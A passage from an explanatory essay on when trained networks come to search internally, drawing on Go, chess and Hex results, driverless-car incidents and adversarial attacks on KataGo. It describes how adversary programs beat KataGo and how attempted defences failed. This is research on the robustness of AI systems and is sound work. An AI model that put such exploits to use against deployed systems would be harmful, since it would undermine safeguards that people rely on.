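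Wentworth compares this to the 2019 argument from compression, because in both cases a limit on storage favors a general solution. One commenter took the theorem to imply that networks trained on complex, open-ended tasks will build and use models of their environments. That is plausible, but the theorem requires perfect decisions and minimal storage, and ordinary training doesn't guarantee either.

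### Extensions in 2026

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result of Richens and colleagues to agents that act partly at random. The theorem then requires $\delta$ to be less than one half. Some such limit is necessary, as the sticky door shows. A robot that chose its turn by flipping a coin would succeed half the time. That is always at least half the best possible chance, so the robot could meet a $\delta$ of 0.5 without knowing how often the door opens. Below that limit, randomness makes the estimates less accurate, but deeper goals can still make the error as small as desired.

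Cifuentes also simplifies the goals. A goal like "at most 7 openings in ten pushes" combines many sequences, because the openings can happen in any order. One can still recover a model from an agent that can handle only goals with two alternative sequences, provided the sequences are long enough.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, requires good performance only on average, not on every goal. This matters because some mistakes cost very little. If one option succeeds with probability $\tfrac12+m$, the other succeeds with probability $\tfrac12-m$, and the agent picks the worse one with probability $w$, then its shortfall from the best possible performance is

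$$\delta=w\,\frac{4m}{1+2m}.$$

In the door example, always making the wrong choice produces a shortfall of 38% at $k=7$ but 97% at $k=9$. An agent with a small average shortfall can therefore still be wrong about close comparisons. The resulting limit on error includes a term proportional to the average shortfall, and deeper goals don't reduce that term.

Nayebi also considers agents that can't see the whole state. Suppose two histories end with the same observation but clearly favor opposite bets about what will happen next. An agent whose memory doesn't distinguish the histories must do badly on at least one of them, so an agent that does well on both has to remember something about the past. But even perfect bets at even odds reveal only which outcome is likelier. To recover the probabilities, a researcher has to offer bets at several odds. With ten evenly spaced odds and perfect betting,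 the typical error in the recovered probabilities is at most 0.05.

Nayebi concludes that, in general, a system needs to represent only the distinctions that its goals test in order to perform well. The paper cites two other extensions from 2026, by Khetarpal and colleagues and by Harwood and colleagues, for environments that the agent can fully observe.

### Having a model without searching

None of these theorems proves that an agent searches. Richens, Everitt and Abel note that their result shows that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it. The conference proceedings list their paper as *General agents need world models* (2025), but "contain" describes the theorem better than "need".

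A robot could answer every question about ten pushes with a stored rule: turn left if $k$ is at least 7, and otherwise turn right. A researcher would recover the same estimate of 0.7, but the robot would never have predicted the result of either option. The rule is a heuristic, and its threshold contains the information. The theorem holds regardless of how the agent works, so it doesn't show whether an agent uses a rule like this or calculates both probabilities and compares them.

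Recovering a model from behavior is also different from finding one inside a network. Each answer is only a left or a right turn, and the researcher gets the figure 0.7 by comparing several answers. A trained network's weights determine all the answers, so they must contain the information, but it could be scattered across many separate rules. Evidence of a mechanism has to come from the network's internals, as it did for Sokoban. The method of Richens and colleagues may also miss knowledge that a probe would find, if an agent has an accurate model but plans badly.

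A world model alone doesn't make a system a learned optimizer, and some safety researchers even propose building systems that only predict and never act, because they consider agents more dangerous. But a world model could make search easier to learn. In the budget model, learning to predict consequences is part of the training that search requires. A system that serves many goals has to learn this anyway, so search could take less additional training if the information is in a form that search can use. This is an indirect reason to expect varied goals to favor search, but nobody has proved it.

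### A service with one fixed goal

Suppose the robot's only job is to get through the sticky door. It can keep pushing until the door opens, which eventually works whether the door opens on 70% of pushes or 7%. The robot must in some sense represent that pushing can work, but not how often. Even a goal that depends on the probability may reveal very little about it. If the robot only ever faced the choice with $k=6$, a right turn would show only that the door opens more than about 65% of the time.

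These theorems therefore don't show that a service with one fixed goal needs a full model of its environment. This gives some support to the idea that narrow services can manage with less general knowledge. But the theorems don't rule out such a service learning a full model, and the Sokoban networks learned how boxes move even though they were trained on only one task.

It can also be hard to say whether a service has one goal. A navigation service, for example, does one job but accepts any destination. The goal "eventually reach the station" has depth 1, so the main theorem gives no useful bound for it. The result for agents that look one step ahead doesn't apply either, because the station may be many steps away. If customers can request several stops in order, with alternatives if a road is closed, the goals become more like those in the main theorem.

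A system with a single goal may still need to model its environment if conditions change. Richens and Everitt's causal result applies to an agent with just one decision task, provided it has to perform well across a large enough set of changes. A fraud classifier might meet that condition if it had to stay accurate through many kinds of change without retraining.

The theorems also concern what a system can do, not what its developers use it for. A service adapted from a foundation model to pursue a single goal may therefore still have the world model that the original network's wider abilities required.

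## Do very high performance demands push a narrow system toward search?

Users can demand better results from a service even if its task and inputs stay the same. Hubinger and colleagues hypothesize that every level of performance requires some minimum amount of optimization. Fewer policies meet a stricter standard, so finding one takes more bits of optimization. This optimization can happen in advance, when training tunes the network, or at run time, when the network searches.

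The hypothesis covers how much optimization a task needs, not where it happens. The budget model helps with that. Suppose again that it takes 1,000 training bits to build any search and 10 more for each bit of search, up to 50. Reaching a standard of $B$ bits in $N$ instances takes $NB$ training bits with heuristics alone, and $1000+10B$ if search supplies everything. With 100 instances, search is cheaper when

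$$100B>1000+10B,$$

which means any standard above about 11 bits. With 10 instances, heuristics are always cheaper, however high the standard. A higher standard therefore favors search only when there are enough distinct instances. It helps because the startup requirement stays the same while the search does more work.

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues thought that Go, chess and shogi were already demanding enough to push a system toward search, so they conjectured that a network playing strong chess unaided would plausibly have to search internally.

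### Go with and without tree search

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) introduced the Go program AlphaGo Zero in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*. Its network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. A tree search uses these outputs to explore possible continuations, and usually finds better moves than the network's first choice. The program plays itself using the search, and training adjusts the network to predict the moves the search favored and the winner of each game. The improved network then makes the search stronger.

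After the program had trained for 40 days on 29 million games, Silver and colleagues measured how much of its strength came from search. On the Elo scale, a 200-point lead means about a 75% chance of winning. The network alone, always playing its most probable move, was rated 3,055. With five seconds of search per move, the program was rated 5,185, a large enough lead to beat the network alone in practically every game.

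But AlphaGo Zero's network was already strong without external search, with a rating of 3,055. AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015, was rated 3,144 and used tree search on 176 graphics processors. By the Elo formula, the network alone would be expected to win about 37% of its games against AlphaGo Fan. It was still far below the standard of 2017.

Search also takes a lot of computation when the performance standard is high. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) trained a small chess network of the same general kind for two and a half days on eight processors, then tested it against the chess engine Stockfish 13 with different amounts of search.

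| Searches per move | Elo rating | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

The first 100 searches added more strength than the other 99,900. A developer already using 100,000 searches might do better to train the network further than to increase search another tenfold.

### Replacing search with training in Hex

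The best measurement of the tradeoff between training and search comes from the board game Hex. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* found that ten times as much training could replace about fifteen times as much search. This held until the search examined only one position, so training could replace the external search completely. At that rate, a network without search would need roughly 200 times as much training to match one that examines 512 positions per move.

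Jones had expected computation at run time to be much cheaper than computation in training, so he was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. His explanation, which resembles the budget argument, is that a search has to optimize only for the current position, while training has to optimize for all of them. The exchange rate also compares multiples, not amounts, so fifteen times the computation for one move can still be tiny next to the computation used in training.

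Perfect play is the upper limit of performance in Hex, and Jones's best programs reached it on boards of up to 9 by 9, using a 64-position search. Until they reached that limit, each tenfold increase in training added about 500 Elo points. The training needed for perfect play grew sevenfold each time the board gained a row and a column. If that trend continued, a 13-by-13 board would take about 2,400 times as much training as a 9-by-9 one. More training can meet even the highest standard on a small enough problem, but the amount needed rises steeply with the problem's size.

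### Strong chess without a search program

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tried to play chess without search. They took positions from 10 million human games and used the engine Stockfish 16 to evaluate every legal move in each position for 50 milliseconds, which produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning. They then trained transformers to predict the estimate for a given position and move. To choose a move, a simple program runs the network once for each legal move and plays the move with the highest predicted chance of winning.

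The largest network has 270 million weights. It earned a rating of 2,895 in fast online games against people. It also solved about 95% of a set of chess puzzles, which required getting the whole sequence of moves right. Only 1.3% of the puzzles' starting positions were in the training data, so memorizing can't explain this. In a tournament among programs, however, it was rated only 2,299, well below the 2,711 of the engine it had learned to imitate, Stockfish with 50 milliseconds per move.

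The network also had a little help from Stockfish in overwhelmingly won positions. Many moves there had nearly the same predicted value, and the network sometimes switched between winning plans without finishing the game. When its top five moves all had predictions above 99%, the researchers had Stockfish confirm those predictions and choose among the moves.

Networks have improved since. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on games that the chess program Leela Chess Zero had played against itself using search. Running once per move, the transformer was rated 2,374, compared with 2,299 for the 2024 network on the same scale, and it used less than a fiftieth of the computation. According to *CHSM8* (2026), search added about 310 points to the rating of a network called ChessLFM and made each move take 30 times as long, but two other networks in the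 paper beat ChessLFM with search while using none themselves.

The strongest chess programs nevertheless all search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports April 2026 ratings of 3,652 for Stockfish and 3,444 for Leela, on a different scale from the ratings above. When Monroe and colleagues put their network inside Leela's tree search, Leela became more than 100 points stronger, and the combination beat Stockfish in several tournaments.

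In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) tried to close the gap by training Monroe and colleagues' network specifically to play without search. Their best version gained only about 17 points. They also advise against calling such networks "grandmaster-level", because the evidence comes from fast online games and tournaments between programs, and nobody has tested the networks in slow, formal games.

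### Why "searchless" doesn't mean heuristic

These results show that playing strong chess doesn't require a separate search program at run time. They are compatible with the 2019 conjecture, which predicted that a network playing without such a program would search internally. "Searchless" describes only the code around the network, so the network itself may still search.

The 270-million-weight network has 16 layers, and each can build on the results of the one before. It could follow a line of play a little further in every layer, much as the Sokoban network extends its paths. Ruoss and colleagues tested smaller networks with different numbers of layers but the same number of weights. Those with 2 layers solved 55% of the puzzles, those with 8 layers 80%, and those with 16 layers 81%. Doubling the depth again didn't help. One might expect extra layers to help if the network searches step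 by step, but they would also help heuristics that build on one another. Accuracy also didn't rise steadily with depth, since networks with 4 layers did worse than those with 2.

Results on long combinations are similarly ambiguous. Miłosz and colleagues tested Monroe and colleagues' network on positions with a forced checkmate. It solved 99.9% of the positions with mate in one move, 93% with mate in three and 58% with mate in five. A network that searches internally would run out of layers on long combinations. A network of heuristics would also fail more often on them, because there are more kinds of long combination than it could store rules for.

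We can't tell from the training method whether the transformer searches. Stockfish reached its estimates by searching, but the transformer was trained only on the estimates, so it may have learned to reach similar ones in another way. Researchers have found signs of look-ahead in a related chess network, so it is risky to assume that these networks contain only heuristics. Finding out would take experiments like those on Sokoban networks, in which researchers altered the evaluation of one option and checked whether the choice changed.

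The program that runs the 2024 network also compares moves. It looks only one move ahead, but choosing the best of about 30 legal moves supplies up to 5 bits of optimization at run time. In Monroe and colleagues' tests, evaluating the position after every legal move added 92 points compared with playing the network's first choice.

### Average results and guarantees

An Elo rating measures average results, so a network can have a high rating and still blunder in some positions, as long as those positions are rare. A network that avoids serious mistakes on 99% of its moves will still make at least one in about a third of 40-move games.

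Hubinger and colleagues' hypothesis covers both guaranteed and average performance, but the two standards can favor different solutions. Suppose a service handles 1,000 different instances, and 10 of them make up 90% of its cases. With 3,000 bits, training can do well on those cases by using 300 bits on each of the 10 common instances and ignoring the rest. To guarantee the same quality in every instance, it has to cover all 1,000. Heuristics then get only 3 bits per instance, compared with 51.5 for search in the earlier example. Demanding a guarantee therefore has much the same effect as adding instances, even though the inputs haven't changed.

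Training a system to do better on difficult cases can also lower its average performance. Miłosz and colleagues trained one version of their network only on puzzles. Its accuracy on 100,000 puzzles rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, but its rating fell by about 258 points. "Very high performance" could mean high puzzle accuracy or a high rating, and a developer who raises one may lower the other.

Search alone doesn't guarantee a correct answer. An exhaustive search can prove that a checkmate is forced by examining every reply. AlphaGo Zero's tree search examines only some moves, guided by the network, so it can miss a reply to which the network gives a low probability. Opponents have beaten strong Go programs despite their search. But if a service has to *prove* that an answer is safe, something has to check the alternatives, because a network's confident prediction isn't proof.

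### Putting the search outside the network

Hubinger and colleagues suggest that programmers build an explicit search into the system and have the network supply only the objective, which estimates how good each option is. The more optimization the explicit search performs, the less an internal search would add to the network's performance.

In the example with 100 instances, suppose the standard is 40 bits and a program outside the network supplies 30. The network has to provide only the other 10, which is below the 11-bit threshold, so heuristics are the more efficient way to provide them.

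This works because the standard is fixed. If training rewards every improvement without limit, an external search that supplies $y$ bits changes the total for each instance to

$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x+y.$$

The best $x$ is the same as before, because $y$ is a constant. The external search therefore reduces the incentive only if the two searches overlap, meaning that a network that looks ahead mostly finds what the program would have found anyway. The diminishing returns Braun reports suggest that the overlap could be large, since a little search captures most of the benefit.

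Running an external search program alongside a network reduces the network's incentive to search, but training the network to predict the program's results may increase it. AlphaGo Zero's network is trained to predict which moves its tree search will favor, and performing a small search might be a good way to do that. Leela's networks also learn this way, and researchers found look-ahead in one of them.

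If outside computation is limited, the incentive for internal search returns. With only 10 bits from the program, the network in the example has to supply 30, and internal search is again the more efficient option. In practice, the effect depends on which resource is limited. When the limit is on total time per decision, as in a chess tournament, a network that searches internally may be larger and slower, in which case the program can examine fewer positions. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) mentions this as a reason to use smaller networks when time is short. When developers remove the search program but allow the network to be as large as necessary, nothing discourages internal search.

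External search is also easier to supervise. Programmers can record every option it considers and each option's score, and they can limit how far ahead it looks. But the scores still come from a network that nobody fully understands. Hubinger and colleagues warn that a learned estimate of the objective can be wrong on unfamiliar inputs, and a strong search would then find options that exploit the error. The network may also take over other parts of the search. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024), a language model kept track of the position and supplied the legal moves, so the search no longer relied on a game program for the rules.

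### Paying once or paying for every use

Developers can often choose between more training and more search, partly on the basis of cost. Suppose the exchange rate between training and search in Hex applied to a commercial service that costs 1 million dollars to train and 1.5 cents per request to search. Ten times as much training would cost another 9 million dollars and reduce the cost of search to 0.1 cents per request. The extra training would pay for itself after about 640 million requests, which a popular service would receive but a specialized one might never reach. Services that do one job for a few customers could therefore have more reason to search than general ones, the opposite of what the case for narrow services would suggest.

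Training is likely to be enough when the system only needs to perform well on average and the cases have a lot in common. A fraud classifier can probably improve for a long time by learning finer distinctions between payments. Search is likely to be more efficient when each case needs its own answer and the system can check candidates easily. A service that plans delivery routes might benefit from search, because it can quickly add up the length of any proposed route but will rarely see the same set of addresses twice.

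With either option, the developer still doesn't know whether the network itself will search. Extra training could produce better heuristics, or it could build some of the search into the network. If a developer removes a search program to save money and trains the network until it performs just as well without it, a learned optimizer might replace a search that anyone could inspect.

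## What happens when a narrow service must handle rare and open-ended inputs?

A developer can define a service's job and performance standard, and so limit what it produces, but still have little control over its inputs. A driving system has one job, but almost anything can turn up on a road. A translation system may receive any text a person can write, including new slang. A customer support system answers questions about one company's products, but customers mix several problems, leave out important details and ask about situations the company never planned for. Such inputs arise even when nobody is trying to make the service fail.

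Unfamiliar inputs can be unfamiliar in different ways:

- *Rare cases of a known kind.* A traffic light without power is unusual, but a driver who knows the rule can treat it as a four-way stop.
- *New kinds of case.* No stored rule fits, so the system has to work out a response or fall back on something safe, such as pulling over.
- *Change over time.* Inputs that used to be rare become common, or a response that used to be right becomes wrong.

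Whether a case is merely rare or a new kind of case depends on how one describes it. A closed freeway lane is familiar if the category is "construction zone", but workers can arrange cones, signs and trucks in endless ways. Hubinger and colleagues had the same difficulty in saying what counts as one instance.

### The arithmetic of rare cases

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that we rank a service's cases from most to least common, and the $k$-th case has a frequency proportional to $k^{-1.5}$. The 4th case then comes up an eighth as often as the 1st, and the 100th a thousandth as often. Suppose also that each heuristic handles exactly one case. If a network has heuristics for the $K$ most common cases, the share of inputs it leaves uncovered is

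$$\frac{\sum_{k>K}k^{-1.5}}{\sum_{k\geq 1}k^{-1.5}}\approx 0.77\,K^{-0.5}.$$

| Heuristics ($K$) | Share of inputs left uncovered | How often the rarest covered case comes up |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.6% | Once in 2,600 inputs |
| 10,000 | 0.77% | Once in 2.6 million |
| 1,000,000 | 0.077% | Once in 2.6 billion |

The first 100 heuristics cover more than 92% of inputs. After that, cutting failures tenfold takes a hundred times as many heuristics. It also takes about a thousand times as much data if each case has to occur naturally in the training data, because the additional cases are rare.

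If the $k$th most common type of input has a frequency proportional to $k^{-a}$, with $a$ greater than 1, cutting the share of inputs that no heuristic covers tenfold takes $10^{1/(a-1)}$ times as many heuristics. That is 10 times as many when $a$ is 2, and 100,000 times as many when $a$ is 1.2. Real inputs may not follow a formula like this.

In the budget model, search becomes more attractive as the number of instances grows. Here that number depends on how many failures the developer will tolerate. Limiting failures to 1% of inputs requires about 5,900 heuristics, while limiting them to 0.1% for the same task requires about 590,000. A network with only 100 heuristics, plus a procedure that works out a good response to 90% of the remaining inputs, would fail on about 0.76% of all inputs. The procedure would therefore reduce failures as much as 9,900 additional heuristics would.

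The calculation favors having some procedure for cases that nobody prepared for, but that procedure doesn't have to be internal search. It could also be a fixed algorithm that works in most situations, or a call to a human.

The pressure toward optimization is also weaker when rules can be combined. A driver who knows "slow down on wet roads" and "give cyclists extra room" can respond sensibly to a cyclist in the rain without a separate rule for that case. If every pair of rules covers a new case, $K$ rules cover about $K^2/2$ cases. The uncovered share then falls roughly as $1/K$, so a tenfold cut takes only ten times as many rules. Combining rules works less well when they conflict. If a police officer waves traffic through a red light, the driver has to know which instruction takes priority.

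### Services that have to predict people

Many unusual inputs involve people doing unusual things. Hubinger and colleagues suspect that if a network learns to reason about people's goals, it could reuse that ability to do its own optimization. They suggest that predicting people might even require the network to imitate human judgment, including the motives behind each choice.

This argument also applies to services that don't explicitly forecast behavior. When people produced the training data, a model of people can help a network predict it. A translation system could use such a model to infer what the writer of an ambiguous sentence meant. A support system that receives the message "it broke again" has to infer whether the customer wants a repair, a refund or an apology.

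A network can predict a lot of behavior without modeling goals. For example, a simple rule can predict that a car that signals left and drifts left will probably change lanes. Goals are more useful for explaining unfamiliar behavior. A patrol car that weaves slowly across a freeway looks erratic unless one knows that the officer is holding back the traffic behind, a maneuver called a traffic break.

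The least certain step is reusing the search to choose the network's own actions. A network might compare another driver's options, conclude that the driver will probably merge, and feed that single prediction into a rule about braking. It would then contain a search, but the search's objective would be the network's estimate of what the other driver wants. To pursue an objective of its own, the network would have to apply the comparison to its own actions. Training might well produce this, because adapting existing machinery should take less training than building it from nothing. Hubinger and colleagues offer this reuse as a theoretical consideration and don't test it.

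### How driverless cars handle rare events

Driving is a useful real-world example because some companies now run cars with no one at the wheel, and regulators publish some of what goes wrong. The largest American operator is Waymo. In February 2026, its roughly 3,000 vehicles drove more than four million miles a week, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). At that rate, an event that occurs once in a million miles happens about four times a week.

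Developers can prepare a system for rare events by simulating them. Waymo (2026) describes a simulator, the Waymo World Model, that generates what a car's cameras and laser sensors would detect in events such as a tornado or an encounter with an elephant. The company says most simulators in the industry learn only from driving data that their developers collected. Waymo instead adapted Genie 3, a general model from Google DeepMind already trained on a very large and varied set of videos, so the simulator can produce situations that Waymo's cars have never encountered. In terms of the table, developers no longer have to wait through millions of ordinary inputs for one rare case.

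A narrow service can therefore depend on a broad model without being broad itself. Genie 3 supplies simulated roads, and a separate system drives on them. But these roads can make the driving system's training more varied, and the 2019 argument is about variety in training.

Simulating a kind of event doesn't guarantee a good response to every version of it. Waymo's simulation examples from February included a flooded suburban street. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* reports that in April, a Waymo car reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit and slowed down but did not stop. The company may never have used that simulation to train its cars, and a fast road is different from a quiet street, but flooded roads evidently include cases that need separate attention.

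Developers also use explicit rules. After the flood, Waymo changed its weather-related restrictions and its maps on the same day, and it later recalled 3,791 vehicles. Restrictions like these narrow the range of situations the cars meet without requiring the network to become more general.

### Asking a human

When a Waymo car is unsure, it can ask a human agent at a remote center for help. The company had about 70 of these agents on duty at any time in February 2026. Waymo said in a letter to Senator Edward Markey that a car may ask about an ambiguous situation even if it could confidently proceed. The agent answers a question or suggests a path, and the car can reject the advice. Most of the time, according to the letter, the car resolves its question before an agent answers.

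Other companies have similar arrangements. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) gives an unusual road closure as an example of when one of Aurora's driverless trucks might request human judgment. If nobody responds, the truck is supposed to do something safe, such as pulling off the freeway. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, told the senator that its agents can approve choices that take a vehicle outside its "pre-approved driving behavior". This is close to the arrangement in the calculation above, with prepared responses for ordinary cases and a person for some of the rest.

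It is hard to tell how much the cars depend on this help. Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked seven companies how often their agents intervene, and all seven refused to say, according to its report *Remote Back Seat Operators*. In its letter, Waymo said only that requests per mile have fallen materially over time. The number of agents gives only a rough upper limit. Seventy agents on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours a week, or one hour for every 340 miles driven. If a request took 30 seconds of an agent's time, they could answer about one every three miles, but the true rate could be anywhere below that.

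Human help can also be wrong. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. It sent a remote agent a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals, and the agent answered "No". The car then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car's initial response had been correct. The companies present the car's ability to reject bad advice as a safeguard, but it didn't prevent this error.

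The incident came a month after Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles to update their software. Texas officials had counted at least 19 illegal passes of school buses since the start of the school year, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). Stopped school buses are a known case with a clear rule, so the problem can't have been that nobody anticipated them.

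### Rare cases that arrive together

The calculation treats inputs as independent, but one event can produce thousands of rare cases at once. In December 2025, a power outage affected nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars had a rule for dark traffic signals and crossed more than 7,000 of them in one day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). However, the cars sometimes sent requests for a human to confirm that it was safe to go. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog built up, and some of the waiting cars added to the congestion.

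In a hypothetical case, 1,000 cars ask for help at once, and 70 agents each take 30 seconds per request. The last car waits about seven minutes, which is long enough to block many other vehicles at an intersection.

Some of the vehicles in the way were other robotaxis. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a research center on technology and law, suggested that clearing such a jam might require moving particular cars first. That would be difficult if the system treats each car as independent. Many familiar cases had combined into an unfamiliar one, and a better rule for a single dark traffic signal might not have resolved it.

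Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks early in its deployment, and they had worked during smaller outages, but the fleet had since grown. A successful service can therefore change its own inputs by growing, even if the outside world stays the same. Waymo responded to the outage by giving its cars information about regional outages so that they could proceed more decisively.

### Corrections that come afterward

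Expanding a service also changes its inputs. Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in 2025, where construction zones make mistakes at high speed dangerous. The company paused freeway rides in May 2026 and recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June because the software sometimes failed to recognize closed ramps and construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

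The problem came back after those corrections. On November 5, three cars drove into a construction zone, and the next day another tried to get past officers conducting a traffic break. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11, according to *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* in The Straits Times. Within days, Waymo filed two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where people direct traffic by hand, according to *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* in The Machine Record, an incident register.

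The construction zones show the drawback of relying on the base optimizer, which can change a network only after a new situation has come up. Developers had almost six months between the May and November incidents, and their corrections still didn't cover everything. A car that could work out for itself what a new arrangement of cones meant would not have needed an update.

The June recall described a failure to recognize closures, which sounds more like a problem of perception than of planning. It doesn't show that the cars needed better search. If a network doesn't detect that a lane is closed, comparing more routes won't help, because it will compare them using a false picture of the road.

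A service can do very well on common cases and still have many rare failures like these to fix. In a letter to Markey, Waymo claimed that its cars had 90% fewer crashes involving serious injury than human drivers in the same areas over its first 127 million driverless miles. That is the company's own figure, but an independent analysis of federal data found that its crash rate per million miles was falling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

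### Generalization or search?

Waymo's service has only one job, driving, but it has still needed simulations from a general model, repeated additions to its rules, and people on call around the clock. This weakens one version of the hope for narrow services, that developers could rely on a modest, fixed set of responses if a system had a single job. A service that handles open-ended inputs needs to generalize, or at least needs some substitute for generalization.

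Researchers can't tell from incident records whether rare inputs have produced search inside a driving network. Suppose a car steers around a fallen tree unlike any in its training. The network may have compared several paths, or it may have learned a general rule about steering toward open road. It's also possible that a planner written by programmers compared the paths outside the network. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need access to the network's internals, as they had with the networks that played Sokoban.

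Remote human agents reduce the pressure for internal search, much as an external search program does, because they do some of the adapting at run time. But human help costs money and can arrive late, so companies have a reason to reduce how often cars need it. If requests per mile are falling, as Waymo says, its software is now making some decisions that people used to make. Either better heuristics or internal search could explain this.

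An experiment with small robots gives more controlled evidence about varied inputs. In *Beyond Specialization*, Jestel, Bach and colleagues (2026) trained networks to steer a simulated robot to a goal using laser distance readings. They generated four types of layout: open spaces with scattered obstacles, mazes, irregular connected passages, and a mixed type that included warehouses and caverns. They trained four of the networks on one type each and a fifth on all four types.

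The network trained on open spaces reached the goal in 99.5% of new open layouts but only 3.3% of mazes, and it crashed in nearly all the rest. The network with mixed training succeeded 91.5% of the time on average. All five networks had the same amount of training, so the mixed network had about a quarter as much practice on each type as that type's specialist. Yet it came within half a percentage point of every specialist on that specialist's own layouts, and did slightly better than the maze specialist in mazes. In the budget model, dividing training among different instances should have hurt performance. The four types evidently had enough in common that practice on one helped with the others.

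Mazes remained the hardest. The mixed network succeeded in 76.7% of them and usually failed by running out of time, which is consistent with avoiding walls well but planning badly. Jestel and colleagues then added an external planner, which used the A* algorithm to find a route and gave the network the direction of the next few steps. The average success rate with the planner was 98.9%, up from 90.2% for a comparable network without it.

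This improvement suggests that varied training had not produced an equally good planner inside the network. But the A* planner worked from a map of the whole layout, while the network had only its laser readings, so the extra information, rather than the search, may explain the improvement. A fairer comparison would give the network the same map without a planned route. If it then did nearly as well as it had with the planner, researchers would have a good reason to look for search inside it.

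## What happens when inputs are chosen to make the service fail?

Fraudsters change their payments until one gets through, and spammers do the same with their messages. A low error rate on past inputs doesn't limit how often a service will fail against such opponents, because they look for the cases that training missed.

Suppose a fraud classifier makes a mistake on one input in a million and always gives the same answer to the same input. Ordinary customers will almost never encounter a mistake, but a fraudster who finds one payment that wrongly passes can send it repeatedly. A fraudster guessing at random would need about 700,000 attempts for an even chance of finding such a payment, but one who learns from each attempt might need far fewer.

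### A weak player that beats KataGo

The best-studied example comes from Go, a board game in which players take turns placing stones and capture their opponent's by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, works much like AlphaGo Zero, with self-play training and an external tree search. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained another program, the *adversary*, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary practiced against a fixed copy of KataGo and used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but had no access to its weights.

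The first adversary caused KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. Training the adversary took 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo. After the researchers added a rule that prevented KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

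A new adversary trained against the patched program found a different weakness. In this *cyclic attack*, the adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. It won all 1,048 games against the patched program when that program played without search. It also won 97.3% of games against the unpatched program when that program used 4,096 *visits* (steps of tree search) per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. Yet amateurs can beat this adversary, because it is bad at Go in general.

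People can use the attack too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the adversary's games and won more than 90% of the time against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. For comparison, The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one in July 2026 when he was given a two-stone advantage. The KataGo versions differed, but the contrast suggests that the program's ordinary strength is a poor guide to its worst mistakes.

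Professionals and enthusiasts had practiced with KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before.

### Why more search helped only a little

| KataGo's visits per move | Cyclic adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

KataGo still lost most games when given more than 2,000 times as much search. At 10 million visits, a single move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

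The search depends on the network to suggest moves and to estimate who will win. In games it lost, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the adversary captured the ring. A search guided by such estimates is unlikely to explore the moves that lead to the loss. A commenter on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of later research on these attacks, suggested that some attacks delay the collapse until it is too many moves ahead for the network to detect.

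Hubinger and colleagues had warned that an external search can go wrong if a network supplies its evaluations, and that seems to have happened with KataGo. Programmers could have inspected every option it considered, but the recorded scores would have been misleading. KataGo was unreliable in unusual positions even though it had a single task with fixed rules, played at a superhuman level on average and used an external search.

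### Three attempts at a defense

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three ways to protect Go programs. They thought Go should be an easy case because an opponent has a limited set of legal moves and people can easily teach beginners to avoid the cyclic attack.

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began training the program on prepared positions to defend it against cyclic attacks. At first, 0.08% of training games started from hand-written positions in which a cyclic attack was under way, and the share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. This worked well against the original adversary, but Tseng and colleagues then trained new adversaries that beat the defended program. The developer added positions from two of the new attacks, and another adversary defeated the updated program.

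Over nine rounds, the researchers trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. The final version of KataGo lost only a low single-digit percentage of games to the adversaries it had trained against, but it did much worse against new ones.

KataGo used a convolutional network, which builds up its representation of the board from small neighboring areas. Its developer had proposed that such a network learns a local method for judging whether a group of stones is safe, which fails on large groups. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, until it played at about the level of top humans. The transformer was also vulnerable. Even the original adversary, which had never trained against a transformer, won 2.5% of games when the transformer used 512 visits.

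The table gives the win rates of new adversaries. The 27% result comes from the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

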